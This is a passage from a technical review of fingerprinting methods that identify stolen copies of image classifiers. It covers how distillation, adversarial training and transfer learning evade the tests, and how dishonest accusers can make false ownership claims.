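Similar classes cannot fully explain the matches. A reference matches only if the perturbation makes it misclassify the image, so a matching rate above 50% means that it misclassifies more than half of the perturbed images. Networks like these misclassify only about one in ten ordinary test images, so the perturbations must exploit something that the references share with the source. Lukas and colleagues found that references trained on the same dataset are more likely to have the same weaknesses, which fits the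 much lower matching rates of references trained on CINIC.

The owner has to set the threshold above the references' matching rates, so the higher those rates are, the more closely a copy must match the source to be identified. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 63% at a budget of 0.01, 75% at 0.025, 84% at 0.05 and 87% at 0.15. The average surrogate's matching rate is 22 points above the threshold at a budget of 0.01, but only 11 points above it at 0.15.

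CEM makes each target class appear about equally often, but it does not restrict which original class is paired with which target. An owner could therefore try to lower the references' matching rate by ruling out pairs of similar classes.

### Copies that CEM misses

CEM failed to identify copies made by adversarial training from scratch, which trains a new network on the source's answers while making it resistant to small perturbations. At a budget of 0.025, these copies matched on 15% of the inputs, below the threshold of 75%. They matched less often than the independent reference models did, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag independent models. The copies averaged 89.75% accuracy, so the copier lost none.

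Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarial training in the search for the inputs, but they did not test this. AnaFP's AUC of 0.983 after adversarial training does not show whether their suggestion would work, because Yang and colleagues applied that training to the source model's existing weights, and a network trained from scratch keeps none of them.

The test also failed when the copier took a network already trained on ImageNet32 and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the source model. When the copier used CINIC images instead, the test still identified the copy. The pre-trained network passed 80% accuracy after a single round of CIFAR-10 training, and Lukas and colleagues suspect that it needed too few updates to pick up the source's weaknesses. This failure could matter a good deal in practice because many people start from a pre-trained network.

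A copier could also try to recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them. A detector reached an AUC of only 0.67 at budgets up to 0.025, but did better on larger perturbations. The owner's queries would be a tiny share of a service's traffic, so a copier using a detector this weak would refuse many ordinary customers for each test query it caught. Keeping the perturbation small therefore helps hide the test as well as limit its effect on the reference models.

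### Larger tests, mostly without CEM

The 2026 studies of AnaFP and LiteGuard used far more test models but left out CEM. Both methods were weakest on distilled copies, with AUCs of 0.756 on CIFAR-10 and 0.786 on CIFAR-100. At the threshold where AnaFP detects 80% of distilled copies, it also flags 22% of independent models. If an owner used that threshold to test ten distilled copies and 90 independent models, AnaFP would flag eight of the copies and about 20 of the independent models.

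The tests are too different to compare CEM's perfect score on retrained copies directly with these results, though it looks much better. Only IPGuard was included in all of them. Its AUC on distilled copies was 0.559 in the AnaFP study and 0.581 in the LiteGuard study by Yang and colleagues, close to its 0.63 in 2021. This supports the finding that inputs near the boundary stop identifying a model when the copy is a newly trained network. It is little help in predicting how CEM would do, because IPGuard is close to guessing in every test and so cannot show which test is harder.

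CEM has had at least one later test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reimplemented it with five surrogates and five references and a budget of 16 grey levels. They recorded the highest matching rate among independent models and the lowest among copies:

| Dataset | Highest independent model | Lowest copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 87% |
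| Ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 46% |
| CelebA (faces) | 21% | 36% |

The inputs separated the two groups on all three datasets, even though the search used only ten models besides the source. But all the copies were fine-tuned versions of the source, which are among the easiest copies to identify. The results also show that a threshold does not carry over between datasets, since the 75% threshold that Lukas and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 would miss the lowest-scoring copies on both ImageNet and CelebA.

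### Models reused for another task

The owner can compute a matching rate only if the suspect model chooses among the same classes as the source. Someone who steals a classifier can keep its backbone, the large part that extracts features from an image, and attach a new output layer for another task. The new model might draw boxes around objects or label every pixel instead of returning a single class for the image, so the owner has nothing to compare with $t$.

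*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether they match an expected class. It perturbs ten groups of ten photographs so that a classifier built on the source's backbone should predict the same classes for all ten images in a group, while the predictions of independent classifiers should vary from image to image. To test a suspect, the owner lists the classes in each output and measures how similar the lists are within each group. A detector built on the stolen backbone, for example, should report much the same objects for all ten images.

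The tests used 50 reused models and 50 independent ones for each pair of tasks. Three datasets and six pairs of tasks gave 18 cases. The AUC was above 0.8 in all of them and at least 0.97 in 13. Results were weaker when the copier also modified the model. On one dataset, the AUC fell to 0.735 for segmentation models that the copier pruned, reused as classifiers, then pruned again and fine-tuned.

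UniReFP did not work on distilled classifiers, with AUCs of 0.445, 0.478 and 0.559 on the three datasets. LiteGuard scored between 0.598 and 0.785 on the same kind of copy. Each figure comes from only ten distilled copies, but the pattern agrees with the other 2026 studies. Unlike a reused model, which keeps most of the source's weights however different its output looks, a distilled copy keeps none of them.

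### When the accuser is dishonest

If the owner is honest, the only question is whether the test makes mistakes. But an ownership dispute would need a judge, who would see only the accuser's model, the inputs and the suspect's answers. A high matching rate is evidence of copying only if independent models rarely match, and a dishonest accuser has an incentive to submit inputs on which they often do.

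Liu and colleagues tested how often such false claims succeed. They made the task harder for the accuser by requiring a timestamped record of the model and inputs from before the suspect model existed. They considered a strict threshold, equal to the lowest matching rate among fine-tuned copies, and a more realistic one halfway between that and the highest rate among independent models. For the conferrable-example scheme, the results were as follows:

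| Independent suspect | Matching rate | Halfway threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 94–99% | 57.5% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 73–94% | 30% | 46% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68% | 28.5% | 36% |

The false claims passed even the strict threshold in every case, so these models, which were not copies, matched more often than some real copies did on a fingerprint made honestly. False claims could also succeed when the accuser's model was less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could pass the halfway threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%.

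This does not contradict CEM's results, since the false claims used inputs that were not made to meet the reference condition. The procedure is vulnerable because it does not verify the accuser's claim that the inputs meet that condition. Liu and colleagues' most direct remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any fingerprint that those models also match, which would check the reference condition on held-out models. An accuser who could submit many claims might learn enough about the judge's models to get around the check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive.

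This remedy requires the timestamp. Without it, an accuser could submit inputs that match one existing model and no others, and the judge could not detect this by testing the inputs on independent models.

The judge could instead generate the inputs. For fingerprints, the judge would need to do this only if a dispute arises, because the inputs depend on a source model that the owner can register beforehand. With CEM, the judge would also have to train the surrogates and references. The judge could avoid this work if the accuser provided a cryptographic proof of having followed the rules, but the proof would also have to cover the training of the source model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

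Developers could also protect themselves by making their models resistant to adversarial examples. In one CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training cut the matching rate under a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, below the halfway threshold. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. Adversarial training lowers the matching rate of copied models too, and CEM's rate on adversarially trained copies was 15%. If this defence became common, the test would be much less useful to honest owners.

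### Registering the answer in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes false claims to accusers' freedom to choose the expected answers. CEM, for example, uses whatever wrong class the source model gives at the end of the search as the expected answer. FIT-Print requires the owner to register a fixed pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, together with the model and the test inputs. The owner perturbs the inputs until the source model's outputs reproduce the pattern.

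In one version, each bit comes from comparing the model's outputs on an original image and its perturbed form, and depends on whether their cosine similarity is above or below 0.924. In another version, the bits come from how much each region of an image affects the model's output. In both, the test counts the bits that a suspect model gets wrong.

The threshold comes from a calculation instead of from a set of reference models. If an unrelated model produced each of the $k$ bits by a fair coin toss, the chance that at most a share $\tau$ of them would be wrong is

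$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor\tau k\rfloor}\binom{k}{d}\Big(\frac12\Big)^k$$

Shao and colleagues require this chance to be at most one in a billion. With 256 bits, that allows 80 errors, or a share of 0.316.

They tested both versions on four source models and 48 models derived from them by copying, fine-tuning, pruning, extraction or transfer learning, and both versions identified all 48. They also tested each source's fingerprint on the 36 models derived from the other three sources (144 comparisons in total), and neither version mistook any of these for a copy. IPGuard did so in 30.6% of the comparisons and identified only half of the eight extracted models. They did not test CEM. For each source, two of the other three were trained on a different dataset (dog breeds instead of flowers, or the reverse), so many of these independent models were probably easier to tell apart from the source than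 a competitor's model for the same task would be.

Shao and colleagues also simulated accusers who tried to make the registered pattern appear on independent models. The error rates on those models barely changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but they tested only certain false claims, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved the method resists such claims.

The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on the coin-toss assumption. When a service returns full scores, independent models get about half the bits wrong on average, as the assumption implies. When it returns only the top class, the average error rate falls to 0.369 for the first version and 0.399 for the second. If each bit were wrong with probability 0.369, independently of the others, about one unrelated model in 30 would make 80 errors or fewer. Shao and colleagues saw no false alarms in this setting, but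 the one-in-a-billion bound no longer accounts for that result. The top-class version also does not cover models reused for another task.

Fixing the target classes in advance would probably not be enough to protect CEM. Two of the other schemes that Liu and colleagues attacked require specific wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, with a suspect of a different architecture trained on different images, the matching rate under a false claim was 69% for those schemes and 94% for the conferrable-example scheme. On ImageNet, it was 88% for those schemes and 73% for the conferrable-example scheme. Fixing the classes therefore did not reliably make false claims harder, and FIT-Print's resistance may come more from its long bit pattern than from registration alone.

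FIT-Print also needs a trusted institution to keep the timestamped records, and no institution does this yet. Shao and colleagues expect intellectual property offices or AI regulators to take on the role. Until one does, an owner who finds a high matching rate would still have to convince a court that independent models rarely match the same inputs.
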